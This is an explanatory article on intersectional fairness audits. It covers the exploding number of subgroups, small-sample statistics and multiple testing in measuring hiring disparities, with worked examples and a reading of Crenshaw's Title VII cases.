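# Choosing which groups to compare in intersectional fairness analysis: the exploding subgroup problem

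## What an intersectional fairness analysis compares

An intersectional fairness analysis checks whether a system that makes decisions about people treats some of them worse because of a combination of traits, such as being both Black and a woman. The system may be a hiring tool, a credit model or a chatbot. The analyst sorts the people it handles into categories and compares how each fares. The name comes from "intersectionality", a term the American legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined in a 1989 article on how discrimination law handled Black women's claims.

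Most early work on fairness in machine learning compared people on one trait at a time. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and looked at skin tone and gender together. *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (Kong, 2022) lists their error rates as at most 0.3% for white men, 1.7 to 7.1% for white women, 0.7 to 12.0% for Black men and 20.8 to 34.7% for Black women. Comparing all men with all women would have shown a much smaller gap than the one Black women faced.

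### The terms, on one hiring table

An axis is a dimension of identity along which an analyst compares people, such as race or sex. A group is one category on an axis, such as women. Both terms follow Wang (2025), *Identities are not Interchangeable*. An intersectional subgroup consists of the people who share one category on each of two or more axes, such as Black women.

Suppose a firm receives 400 applications, 100 from each of four subgroups, and hires as follows (the numbers are invented).

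| | White | Black | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 110 of 200 (55%) |
| Women | 45 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Both sexes | 105 of 200 (52.5%) | 85 of 200 (42.5%) | 190 of 400 (47.5%) |

The percentages are selection rates, meaning the share of a group's applicants whom the firm hires. A single-axis analysis compares only the rates in the table's margins, 55% against 40% for sex and 52.5% against 42.5% for race. An intersectional analysis compares the rates in the four inner cells, one for each combination of sex and race.

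A fairness metric turns such a comparison into a number. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, give a recipe that covers a large family of them. Take some measure *m* of what the system does, work it out for each group *G* and for everybody together, and count the system as fair if

|*m*(*G*) − *m*(everybody)| < ε for every group *G*,

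where ε is a small tolerance that the analyst picks. With the selection rate in the place of *m*, the requirement is statistical parity: every group should receive the favourable outcome at about the same rate. Other metrics put an error rate there, such as the share of qualified applicants whom the firm turns away. Those need something the table above lacks, namely a record of who was qualified. Another common metric divides where this one subtracts. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate over that of the most selected group, so it is 40/55, or 0.73, for women and 35/60, or 0.58, for Black women.

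The choice of groups can determine whether the firm passes. If ε is 10 percentage points, the firm passes on both axes, because women's and men's rates each differ from the overall rate by 7.5 points and the two races' rates each differ by 5. It fails once the analysis includes the subgroups, because the rate for Black women is 12.5 points below the overall rate and the rate for white men is 12.5 points above it.

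### How a system can look fair on every axis

In that table the single-axis figures at least point the right way. They need not. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a classifier that accepts an applicant if and only if the applicant is a Black man or a white woman. The population splits evenly by race and by sex, and the two traits are independent of each other. With 100 people in each subgroup:

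| | White | Black | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Women | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose a classifier accepts every white woman and every Black man but rejects every Black woman and every white man. If the four groups are the same size, an auditor who checks sex and race separately finds perfect parity, with an acceptance rate of 50% for each sex and each race. The rate for women, for example, is the mean of 100% for white women and 0% for Black women. Kearns and colleagues call it fairness gerrymandering when a system looks fair on each axis separately but is unfair to a combination of groups. The term does not imply intent, since the pattern can arise by accident.

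Switching to an error-rate metric does not help. If half the applicants are qualified, and qualification has nothing to do with race or sex, the classifier's error rates are also equal for men and women, and equal for Black and white people.

The toy example shows that finding no disparity on any single axis puts no useful limit on how badly a subgroup fares, at least when the subgroup makes up a sizeable part of its groups and another subgroup can offset it. Nobody would build this classifier, and a real system's margins would very rarely cancel so exactly. But Kearns and colleagues also trained standard models on real data and found similar, if less tidy, violations in subgroups.

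(A warning about vocabulary: Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, use "gerrymandering groups" for the full list of single-axis groups and subgroups together, which is nearly the remedy for what Kearns and colleagues meant.)

### Harms that add up and harms specific to the combination

Among applicants to the first firm, white women do 15 points worse than white men, and Black men do 10 points worse than white men. Black women do 25 points worse than white men, which is the sum of those two gaps. They are the worst-off subgroup, but the harm to them is additive, meaning they face no penalty beyond the one for being women and the one for being Black.

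If the firm hired 15 Black women instead of 35, they would be 45 points behind white men. The separate penalties for race and gender would account for only 25 of those points, and the other 20 would be specific to the combination.

Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, write this leftover as a formula. For the hiring table it reads

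interaction = rate(Black women) − rate(white women) − rate(Black men) + rate(white men).

The formula gives 35 − 45 − 50 + 60 = 0 for the first firm and 15 − 45 − 50 + 60 = −20 for the altered one. It gives 0 − 100 − 100 + 0 = −200 for the gerrymandered classifier, as far from zero as the result can be.

The difference matters for deciding what to test. At the first firm, an analyst who had only the margins could work out the rate for Black women by adding the rates for women and Black applicants and subtracting the overall rate, which gives 40% + 42.5% − 47.5% = 35%. (This shortcut needs subgroups of equal size; with unequal ones, the analyst can use a regression with one term per group.) At the altered firm, the margins are 30%, 32.5% and 42.5%, so the same calculation gives 20%, but the true rate is 15%. The single-axis figures alone cannot reveal this discrepancy. Removing the sex and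 race penalties would also have different effects at the two firms, raising the rate for Black women to 60% at the first, level with white men, but only to 40% at the second.

So an analyst strictly needs a separate hypothesis for the combined subgroup only when a harm is specific to the combination. When the harms only add together, the analyst may still want to report the subgroup, because its members face a gap of 25 points rather than 15 or 10. That is a stronger reason to describe the subgroup than to treat it as a separate hypothesis.

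Telling the two kinds of harm apart requires all four cells, which published examples do not always include. Kanubala and Valera illustrate intersectional discrimination with a hiring experiment in which employers invited Turkish women less often than women with German-sounding names, and Turkish women in headscarves less often still. Their account includes no women with German-sounding names who wore headscarves. Without that group, separate penalties for ethnicity and the headscarf explain the results just as well.

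They reserve the label "intersectional" for cases where both single-axis gaps are exactly zero, and call a mixture of single-axis and interaction effects "compounded". A firm that hires 60% of three subgroups and 20% of Black women would count as compounded, because the rate for women as a whole drops to 40%. Most people would call that a harm specific to Black women, so the interaction figure is a safer guide than the label.

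### Why "worse than either part" is a poor test

Many auditors check whether a subgroup fares worse than each of its groups taken alone. Additive harm can also produce this result, so it doesn't establish a distinct harm. At the first firm, where the harm is additive, the subgroup's 35% is below both groups' figures of 40% and 42.5%.

In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading this is. They had language models fill in personality and mental-health questionnaires about 10,000 invented Indian personas. In their worked example, the model's ratings start from a Hindu man, and being a woman adds 3 points on anxiety while being Muslim adds 4 points on depression. The Muslim woman is then 5 points from the Hindu man (the long side of a right triangle with sides 3 and 4). That is further than either trait alone would put her, but it is exactly the distance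 produced by adding the two effects, each on its own scale.

They then built 150 datasets from the models' answers, keeping the effect of each trait and removing every interaction. Each dataset had 738 pairs of traits to test. The "worse than either part" rule, with its usual significance test, flagged an average of 66.1 pairs per dataset, all of them false. This is partly because the significance test shuffles the identity labels among the personas, which tests whether identity has any effect at all. A test against the additive prediction made 0.09 false flags per dataset. It did worse when the answers were whole numbers on a questionnaire scale, as real answers are, raising at least one false flag in 20% of datasets against a target of 5%.

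The rule also misses real interactions. If one trait raises a score and the other lowers it, the subgroup can end up near the average even when the combination has an effect of its own.

*ABLEIST* (2025), an audit of hiring scenarios that language models wrote about disabled candidates, reports that scores for two kinds of harm rose by 21% on average when the candidate also belonged to a gender minority, and by a further 25% when they also belonged to a marginalised caste. Scores would also rise with each added trait if the separate effects of disability, gender and caste added together, so the increases alone are not evidence of a harm specific to disabled Dalit women.

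Fairness metrics in general have the same limitation. When Kanubala and Valera simulated loan decisions for 10,000 people with different kinds of bias built in, four standard metrics gave higher scores for additive bias than for pure interaction. That ranking means little because the authors chose how strong to make each bias. A more reliable finding is that the metrics rose steadily as either kind of bias increased, so one cannot tell from a given score which kind produced it.

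### How often the combination matters in itself

On the models' real answers, Rahul and colleagues found an interaction in 3.0% of the pairs they tested, averaged over 13 open models. People's own answers seem to follow a similar pattern. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) finds that in US survey data from 2017 to 2021, adding up the effects of single traits closely predicts how a real subgroup answers. Even though the effects add, these subgroups grow more distinctive with each trait, and their squared distance from the average is 2.5 times as large with three traits as with one. However, survey answers are quite different from hiring decisions, and neither result is enough reason to assume that harms add.

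The face-analysis audit is a counterexample. Across the three systems, the highest error rate was 7.1% for white women and 12.0% for Black men. Even if both rates came from one system that made no errors on white men, adding them would predict an error rate of 19.1% for Black women, but the lowest rate for Black women on any of the systems was 20.8%.

Whether effects add depends on the scale. The first firm's penalties add exactly in percentage points. In ratios, the firm hires Black men at five-sixths the rate of white men and white women at three-quarters, which predicts a rate of 37.5% for Black women. The actual rate is 35%, which implies a small extra penalty. Analysts who report impact ratios and analysts who report differences can therefore disagree about the same table without either having made a mistake.

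An interaction is also not always harmful. The models in the Indian study attributed slightly less anxiety to queer transgender personas than expected from the separate effects of the two labels. Some harms may not appear as interactions in the outcomes an analyst chooses to measure. Crenshaw wrote that what Black women experience is "greater than the sum" of racism and sexism, which a table of rates can test. Wang describes the harm as distinct, rather than as two harms that amplify each other. For example, people might apply a stereotype only to Black women, and an analyst who never measures that stereotype will not find it by subtracting selection rates.

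Looking for distinct harms therefore requires examining subgroups directly, with enough people in each. In the main sample of Rahul and colleagues, no pair involving caste showed an interaction in more than 4 of the 13 models. Many of those pairs had few personas, and 47 combinations of caste and class had too few to test. When the researchers changed only the caste and class labels on individual personas, an interaction appeared in 12 of the 13 models.

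The difficulty gets worse with real applicants, whose identities can't be changed. Each added axis multiplies the number of subgroups without adding people, so the subgroups shrink until a gap between two of them may be due only to chance. Wang calls this the "exploding subgroup" problem and answers that the axes and groups only need to suit the particular use.

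## How to count the subgroups and see what the sample can show

The number of intersectional subgroups is the product of the numbers of groups on each axis. Two sexes and two races give 2 × 2 = 4 subgroups, and adding a third axis with three groups gives 12. If every axis is binary, *n* axes give 2ⁿ subgroups, so each new axis doubles the count.

Himmelreich and colleagues apply this to Europe, where they think a fairness audit may have to cover several thousand subgroups. They assume three binary axes (white or not, cisgender or not, same-sex orientation or not), three categories of gender, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities:

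2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592.

They suspect that even this count is too low, because Europe has more than nine ethnic groups and more than twelve nationalities, and because the list leaves out age, which the law also protects. Splitting age into just two bands would double the count to 5,184.

### Counting partial combinations too

The product counts only full combinations, which place a person on every axis. An analyst may also care about Black women of any age, or about all women. Counting these groups too means adding an "any" option to each axis, multiplying again, and subtracting one for the combination that has "any" on every axis, which is everybody. Ten binary axes give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 full combinations but 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 groups and subgroups in all. In the European example, the count rises from 2,592 to 14,039.

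Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, write the same total as a sum. With *p* axes of *K* groups each, it is

Σ C(*p*, *j*) *K*ʲ for *j* = 1 to *p*, which equals (*K* + 1)ᵖ − 1.

Here *j* is the number of axes a combination uses, and C(*p*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* axes from *p*. For ten binary axes, the sum starts with 20 single-axis groups, 180 two-way subgroups and 960 three-way subgroups.

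Ten axes is realistic, since Molina and Loiseau (2022) say in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* that many real applications involve 10 to 20 protected attributes. Twenty binary axes would give more than a million full combinations, and a sample of 10,000 people would leave at least 99% of them empty.

The count that matters depends on the analyst's goal. A group's selection rate is a weighted average of the rates of the subgroups inside it, so it can't fall outside their range. If the true rates of all 1,024 full combinations lie within a narrow band, the other 58,024 rates must lie there too. Foulds and colleagues prove a version of this for their own metric, which uses ratios. In principle, then, checking the full combinations is enough. The reverse doesn't hold, because broader groups can have similar rates while the full combinations differ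 widely, as in fairness gerrymandering.

The full combinations are often too small to check, so the analyst has to test partial ones instead, which contain more people. Each test adds another chance of a false alarm, so the larger count, which includes partial combinations, matters again.

### Ten thousand applicants

Suppose a hiring tool screens 10,000 applicants and selects 20% of them. The employer records sex in two categories and race or ethnicity in seven, and considers adding four binary axes.

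| Axes | Full combinations | Average number of people | Full and partial combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, race or ethnicity | 14 | 714 | 23 |
| + age 40 and over | 28 | 357 | 71 |
| + disability | 56 | 179 | 215 |
| + citizenship | 112 | 89 | 647 |
| + sexual orientation | 224 | 45 | 1,943 |

The table also shows a statistical reason to keep only the axes that suit the use, as Wang recommends. Each binary axis the employer leaves out halves the number of full combinations and doubles their average size.

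Hardly any subgroup would be close to the average size of 45 people. If Native Americans are 1% of the applicants, there are 100 of them, of whom about 50 are women. If 40% of applicants are 40 or over, about 20 of those women are. If 10% of applicants have a disability, about 2 of the 20 do. Splitting those two women by citizenship and sexual orientation creates four subgroups, at least two of which must be empty.

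If 60% of the applicants are white, the sample includes about 1,620 white men under 40 without a disability. A few large subgroups like this one contain most of the applicants, and most of the others are small.

This arithmetic assumes that the traits are independent, but real traits aren't. Disability becomes more common with age, for instance, so there would probably be somewhat more than two disabled Native American women over 40. The employer should count the actual applicants and use multiplication only to plan ahead.

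Standard research datasets are similarly lopsided. In *Fairness Sample Complexity and the Case for Human Intervention*, Balashankar and Lees (2019) report 19,174 white men, 8,642 white women, 2,616 Black men and 2,129 Black women in the Adult dataset, a set of US census records that researchers often use to test fairness methods. In another standard dataset, of German credit applicants, they found 548 single men and no one recorded as a single woman. An empty subgroup has no selection rate, because the rate would be zero divided by zero, so no fairness metric can include it without an added assumption.

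Splitting by age makes things worse. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, point out that some combinations of race and gender in the Adult data have fewer than 50 people, and that many combinations of race and ten-year age band have exactly one. For a subgroup of one, the selection rate can only be 0% or 100%. (Whether the splitting has any natural stopping point before it reaches individuals is a separate objection, known as the infinite regress.)

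An error rate among qualified applicants can be estimated only from the qualified members of a group. If a quarter of the 50 Native American women are qualified, the sample is 12 or 13 people.

### How uncertain each rate is

The observed rates describe exactly what happened to these 10,000 people. But the employer usually wants to know how the tool treats such applicants in general, including next year's, and for that purpose the 10,000 are a sample. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that should capture the true rate in 95% of repeated samples.

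The textbook formula, called the Wald interval, is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of people. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the width takes four times as many people.

The table compares it with two alternatives. The Wilson interval behaves roughly as if the analyst had added four imaginary people, two selected and two rejected. This changes the interval a lot in a tiny subgroup, but the effect nearly disappears in a large one. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and is designed to err on the side of being too wide.

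| Selected | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 of 714 | 17.1% to 23.0% | 17.3% to 23.1% | about the same |
| 10 of 50 | 8.9% to 31.1% | 11.2% to 33.0% | slightly wider than Wilson |
| 0 of 2 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 65.8% | 0% to 84.2% |
| 1 of 2 | −19% to 119% | 9.5% to 90.5% | 1.3% to 98.7% |

With 714 people, the choice of formula barely matters, and the employer can estimate the rate to within about 3 points. With 50 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to one and a half times the overall rate.

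With 2 people, the observed rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If the true rate is 20%, the tool selects neither person 64% of the time. The Wald formula then gives an interval of zero width, as if it were certain that the tool never selects such people. This is because the formula estimates uncertainty from the observed rate, and *p*(1 − *p*) is zero when *p* is zero. The tool selects exactly one person 32% of the time, and the interval then runs from below 0% to above 100%. This is the only case in which the "95%" interval contains the true rate.

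In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the Adult data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and looked at two girls under 18 in the race category "Other". The usual interval put the gap between the girls and everyone else at −20.4 to −19.2 points. It was this narrow because the two girls had identical outcomes, so its width reflected only uncertainty about everyone else. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, gave the same interval, since resampling two identical outcomes always produces the same outcome. A Bayesian interval, which starts from a stated assumption about the rates, ran from −19.0 to +48.8 points.

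The formula is somewhat unreliable even for groups much larger than two people. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) ran simulations in which 95% Wald intervals from 100 observations contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead, and consider Clopper-Pearson too wide for most purposes. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, also found Wald and the basic bootstrap the least accurate of the methods she compared. Wilson intervals are no harder to compute and agree with Wald in large samples, so there's little reason to use Wald for subgroups.

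Anglin also warns about repeated observations of the same person. Her cases are texts, but the same problem arises with job applications. If one person applies for five jobs, an interval that treats the five rows as five independent people will be too narrow.

### False alarms from many tests

Testing every subgroup also produces false alarms, because a test at the 5% level will flag a difference 5% of the time even when none exists. If the hiring tool treats everyone alike, 14 tests will produce 0.7 false alarms on average, 224 tests will produce 11.2, and testing all 1,943 full and partial combinations will produce about 97. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% with 14 tests, and with 224 tests a false alarm is almost certain.

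These figures assume that each test has a 5% error rate, which won't be true in very small subgroups. An exact test on two people can never detect a shortfall from 20%, so it produces fewer false alarms than expected. A Wald interval for two people misses a true rate of 20% in 68% of samples, so it produces far more. Ferrara and colleagues tried different rules for when to use the Wald formula on 20 random splits of the Adult data. They counted 1,159 violations when they used it almost everywhere, and 1,097 when they required at least 30 people in each of the four cells being compared (favourable and unfavourable outcomes, inside and outside the subgroup). Most of the extra 62 were presumably false alarms.

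The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. It works, but it makes shortfalls in small subgroups much harder to detect. If the tool selected the 50 Native American women at the same 20% rate as everyone else, treated here as a known rate, it would be expected to select about 10. With a single test, 4 or fewer selections would be significant evidence of a shortfall. With a correction for 14 tests, that cutoff falls to 2 or fewer, and with a correction for 224 tests, it falls to zero.

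So adding axes can hide a disparity that a narrower analysis would have found, even in a subgroup whose size hasn't changed. Himmelreich and colleagues propose hypothesis tests for small subgroups but state their formulas "ignoring multiple testing". Anyone who uses those formulas on a long list of subgroups needs to correct for multiple testing.

### Why the largest gap grows by itself

Many fairness reports skip the individual tests and give only the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated subgroups. This gap is biased upward because chance has probably raised the highest observed rate and lowered the lowest one, and both errors widen the gap.

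The effect is large in the hiring example. Suppose again that every subgroup has a true selection rate of 20%, and that all subgroups are the same size. With 14 subgroups of 714 people each, the highest observed rate will average about 22.5% and the lowest about 17.5%, a gap of 5 points. With 224 subgroups of 45 each, the same tool will produce a highest rate that averages about 38% and a lowest that averages about 5%, a gap of more than 30 points. The gap would probably be larger still with realistic, uneven sizes, because in a subgroup of two the tool will sometimes select both people or neither.

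Lum and colleagues were the first to work this out for fairness metrics. They simulated 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups, and varied how much true accuracy differed between groups, including no difference. All six summary measures they tried came out too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups. An auditor who tests a model across 15 age bands and 40 languages could therefore conclude that it is less fair by language, even when the true variation is the same for both.

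That growth depends on the even split. As Lum and colleagues point out, an axis with a few groups of very unequal size can have more bias than one with many equal groups. The bias comes from the noise in each group's estimate, and adding groups usually increases that noise by making the groups smaller.

For one summary measure, the variance of the rates across groups, the bias has an exact formula:

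expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance.

If 224 subgroups had 45 people each and no true differences, sampling noise alone would still give their rates a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. To correct for this, an analyst can estimate the sampling variance of each rate as *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, average these variances across the subgroups, and subtract the average from the observed variance of the rates. The correction goes back to the statistician William Cochran in 1954.

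A bootstrap interval around the corrected variance needs a further correction, because resampling adds a second round of noise to that already in the sample. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with equal true performance, 95% bootstrap intervals around the corrected variance contained the true value in none of 1,000 trials. Subtracting both rounds of noise raised coverage to 99.7%.

The correction changed their conclusion on real data. They trained a model on the Adult data and compared its true positive rate (the share of actual high earners it identified) across race and across age. The differences looked statistically certain until they applied the correction, after which they could not rule out that there were none.

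An analyst can use a corrected variance to judge whether there is any real variation to explain, but not to identify which subgroup fares worst. If there is real variation, the analyst still has to look at particular subgroups, with intervals wide enough to allow for having picked them out of many.

### The smallest gap a subgroup can reveal

The opposite error is to treat a non-significant result as evidence that the tool is fair. Before testing a subgroup, an analyst can work out whether the sample is large enough for the test to detect a disparity.

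Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis that includes the 2025 work, does this calculation for a range of cases. For each overall rejection rate and each subgroup size, it gives the smallest share of rejections within the subgroup that would be significant at the 5% level. For a subgroup of 10 people:

- if the system rejects 30% of everybody, it must reject at least 6 of the 10;
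- if it rejects 40% of everybody, at least 8;
- if it rejects 50% of everybody, at least 9.

(The figures come from a Bayesian test that is slightly lenient at this size. An exact binomial test gives 8 and 9 as well, but needs 7 in the first case.)

When a subgroup is too small, even the most extreme outcome can't be statistically significant. Ferrara calls this the "no-power" zone. If a system rejects 90% of people overall, a subgroup needs at least 35 people to show a significantly higher rejection rate, and at that size the system must reject all of them. Under equal treatment, the chance that all 35 are rejected is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%, the usual cut-off for one side of a two-sided 5% test. With 20 people, the chance is 12%, so even total rejection could easily be bad luck.

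This is a problem for hiring, where most systems reject most people. The more selective the system, the larger a subgroup has to be before its exclusion can be distinguished from chance. The tool in the running example rejects 80% of people, so by the same reasoning a subgroup needs at least 17 members. With a correction for 224 tests, it needs 41, which is nearly the average size of the 224 subgroups.

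A subgroup can meet the minimum size and still be too small for a good test. The *observed* gap has to reach the boundary to count as significant, and a real disparity will often produce a smaller observed gap by chance. In the next table's hypothetical case, the tool's true selection rate is 10% for a subgroup and 20% for everyone else, and the test is an exact test with no correction for multiple testing.

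| People in the subgroup | Selections expected at 20% | Most selections that would still be significant | Chance of detecting a true rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 714 | 143 | 121 | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 10 | 4 | 43% |
| 45 | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| 20 | 4 | 0 | 12% |
| 2 | 0.4 | none possible | 0% |

If a tool halved the chances of Native American women, this test would detect it only 43% of the time. That rate falls to 11% with the correction for 14 tests and to about 0.5% with the correction for 224 tests.

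*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which the uncertainty in each estimated disparity eventually exceeds the disparity itself as subgroups get finer. The paper proposes a training method that penalises a model only for disparities too large to be noise. It acknowledges that the method can fail to certify a real disparity in a small subgroup, and then does nothing to reduce it. An audit has the same trade-off. A finding of "no significant disparity" is informative for the subgroup of 714 but not for the subgroup of 2, so a report should give the size of each subgroup and the smallest gap the audit could have detected in it.

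More data helps, but the amount required grows quickly. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) proves that auditing the largest gap requires a sample at least proportional to the number of groups divided by the square of the gap. Going from 14 subgroups to 224 multiplies that minimum by 16, and looking for a gap half as large multiplies it by another 4.

The requirement is even harder to meet for rare subgroups, because each new batch of applicants adds so few people to them. The employer would need about 85,000 applicants to expect 17 disabled Native American women over 40, and the result would be significant only if the tool rejected all 17. Balashankar and Lees recommend collecting extra data on the subgroups that are short of it. Someone testing a face-analysis system can do that by photographing more people, but an employer can't make more people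 apply. The employer's remaining options are to compare fewer, larger subgroups or to use methods that borrow information from larger groups to make estimates for the small ones.

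## What Crenshaw's choice of four groups did

Wang's main example of a small comparison that was big enough is the article in which Crenshaw introduced intersectionality. In Wang's reading, Crenshaw compared only Black women, Black men, white women and white men. This left out other races, other genders and every other axis, but these four groups were what she needed for her argument at the time. The hiring table above has the same layout.

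In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, Crenshaw (1989) examined three lawsuits that Black women brought under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against discrimination at work. Each outcome depended partly on whom the court would let the women represent.

### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

Five Black women sued General Motors and the car workers' union over layoffs at a St. Louis assembly plant. GM laid off its newest workers first. The women argued that this rule prolonged the effects of earlier discrimination, because GM had hired Black women too late for them to build up seniority. They sued on behalf of Black women specifically.

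According to the Eighth Circuit's 1977 appeal ruling in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis*, GM employed one Black woman at the plant before 1970, a janitor. It hired 6 more in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. In January 1974, GM cut the workforce by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378. It laid off workers hired after May 24, 1968, including every Black woman except the janitor.

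GM had kept women off most of the assembly line until May 1970, citing state laws that limited their working hours. Some women worked in the cushion room, where the plant made car seats, but none of them were Black. The laws can't explain that, since they applied to white women too.

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc*, Judge Wangelin (1976) was willing to hear the plaintiffs' claims as women or as Black workers, but not as Black women. The sex claim failed because GM had hired women for years before Title VII, so the judge saw no past sex discrimination for the seniority system to perpetuate. As Crenshaw points out, those women were white. The judge thought the race claim viable but wanted to merge it with *Mosley v. General Motors*, another race discrimination suit against the same employer. The plaintiffs objected that theirs was not purely a race claim. When the judge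 in *Mosley* refused the merger, the court dismissed the whole case.

People often wrongly say that the court rejected the race claim because GM employed Black men. Crenshaw gives no figures for Black men at the plant. Still, the race claim did not help the women. The *Mosley* plaintiffs later won part of their case, but Crenshaw notes that it did not cover the seniority system. So the sex analysis missed the women's complaint because GM employed white women, and the race analysis never addressed it.

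The Eighth Circuit upheld part of the result for different reasons, relying on two new Supreme Court decisions. It said only that it did "not subscribe entirely" to the lower court's reasoning.

### The fear of "permutation and combination"

In a passage that Crenshaw quotes, Judge Wangelin also warned that recognizing Black women as a class could lead to new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination", and open a "hackneyed Pandora's box". This is an early legal form of the exploding subgroup problem, although he was concerned about the number of legal categories, not the number of people in each.

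The arithmetic is correct. Title VII lists five grounds (race, colour, religion, sex and national origin), and even two groups on each would give 32 full combinations. But a court only has to rule on the combination that a plaintiff brings, and the plaintiffs here had brought one.

Crenshaw replies in a footnote by comparing Black women's claims with those of white men. A white man who sues for "reverse discrimination" typically relies on a combination of race and sex as well. He can't prove race discrimination alone if the employer treats white women well, and he can't prove sex discrimination alone if it treats Black men well. Yet Crenshaw knew of no case in which a court had rejected a white man's claim for combining the two. Courts had already allowed white men to bring the compound claims that supposedly opened a Pandora's box, and they saw a compound class only when the plaintiffs were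 Black women.

### Moore v. Hughes Helicopters

Tommie Moore, a Black woman who worked for a helicopter manufacturer, alleged race and sex discrimination in promotions to supervisory and upper-level craft jobs. She wanted to represent all the Black employees and all the women. The courts let her represent only Black women, the class Judge Choy names at the start of the Ninth Circuit's 1983 opinion.

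The court refused to let Moore represent all women, noting that she had complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination charges, "only as a Black female". The court said this raised serious doubts about whether she could represent white women. Crenshaw answers that a white woman who complains of discrimination "against females" is no better placed to speak for all women. The white woman's claim looks more general only because she has no reason to mention her race.

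Crenshaw also reports what share of first-level supervisory posts each subgroup held between 1976 and 1979. Her percentages correspond to whole numbers of people if Hughes had 56 such supervisors in 1976 and 91 in 1979. The counts below are reconstructions that assume those totals.

| | 1976 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 43 (76.8%) | 64 (70.3%) |
| Black men | 5 (8.9%) | 10 (10.9%) |
| White women | 1 (1.8%) | 3 (3.3%) |
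| Black women | 0 (0%) | 2 (2.2%) |
| Everyone else | 7 | 12 |
| Total | 56 | 91 |

These are shares of posts, not selection rates, because they don't account for the number of candidates in each subgroup. Still, white women were nearly as rare among supervisors as Black women, and men held 85 of the 91 posts in 1979. Figures for all women would have been useful evidence for Moore, but the ruling prevented her from using them.

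In the GM case, the court grouped Black women with white women, whose jobs hid the exclusion of Black women. The court in *Moore* instead separated the two groups, which left the plaintiff with too few people to prove discrimination.

### How the definition of the group changes significance

Moore sued under a theory of disparate impact, which in US law means that a neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group, whatever the employer's intent. Such a case depends heavily on statistics. Crenshaw notes that whether the impact is statistically significant is linked to how the court defines the protected group, though a court might treat these as separate questions. There may be too few Black women employees for a significant result, so a Black woman may want to use figures that also include white women, Black men or both.

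The Ninth Circuit's reasoning shows how severe this can be. The court said that even if the share of Black women among supervisors should match their share of the workforce, promoting just two would have been enough to reach the expected number. It therefore declined to find even a preliminary case of disparate impact.

If chance alone would put an average of two Black women among 56 supervisors, it would put none there about 13% of the time, so even complete exclusion would not be significant at the usual 5% level. A count of zero would be significant only if the expected number were about 3.7 or more, which put Moore's class in what Ferrara calls the "no-power" zone.

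Suppose that women of all races made up 20% of the eligible workforce (an invented figure). We would then expect about 18 women among the 91 supervisors of 1979 by chance. A count of 6 or fewer, as at Hughes, would occur by chance only about once in 3,000 tries. The employer's promotions are the same, but a test that was hopeless with the smaller group is very strong with the larger one.

The court made the test even harder by counting only Black women it considered qualified, and it held that Moore had not shown there were any. For the upper-level labour jobs, it supported this with a figure for Los Angeles, where Black women held 0.2% of comparable jobs. With that benchmark, an employer could fill more than 1,800 jobs without hiring any Black women before the absence of Black women became statistically significant. The benchmark may also reflect discrimination by other employers, in which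 case each employer could use the others' discrimination to excuse its own.

But a significant result from pooling all women would show that Hughes disadvantaged women, but not whether Black women faced a distinct disadvantage. Pooling also helps only when white women share the harm. At GM, adding white women to the figures hid the harm to Black women.

### Payne v. Travenol

In March 1972 two Black women and a Black man sued Travenol Laboratories, which ran a pharmaceutical plant in Cleveland, Mississippi. They alleged race discrimination, and the court at first let them represent all Black employees and applicants. In May 1973 one of the women, Willie Mae Payne, added a claim of sex discrimination. A week later the man withdrew for religious reasons. In December 1974 the court removed Black men from the class at the employer's request.

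Judge Orma Smith (1976) recounts in *Payne v. Travenol Laboratories, Inc.* that all three named plaintiffs were Black women by the time of the trial. The court found that Travenol had discriminated by both race and sex, but the relief it ordered covered only Black women.

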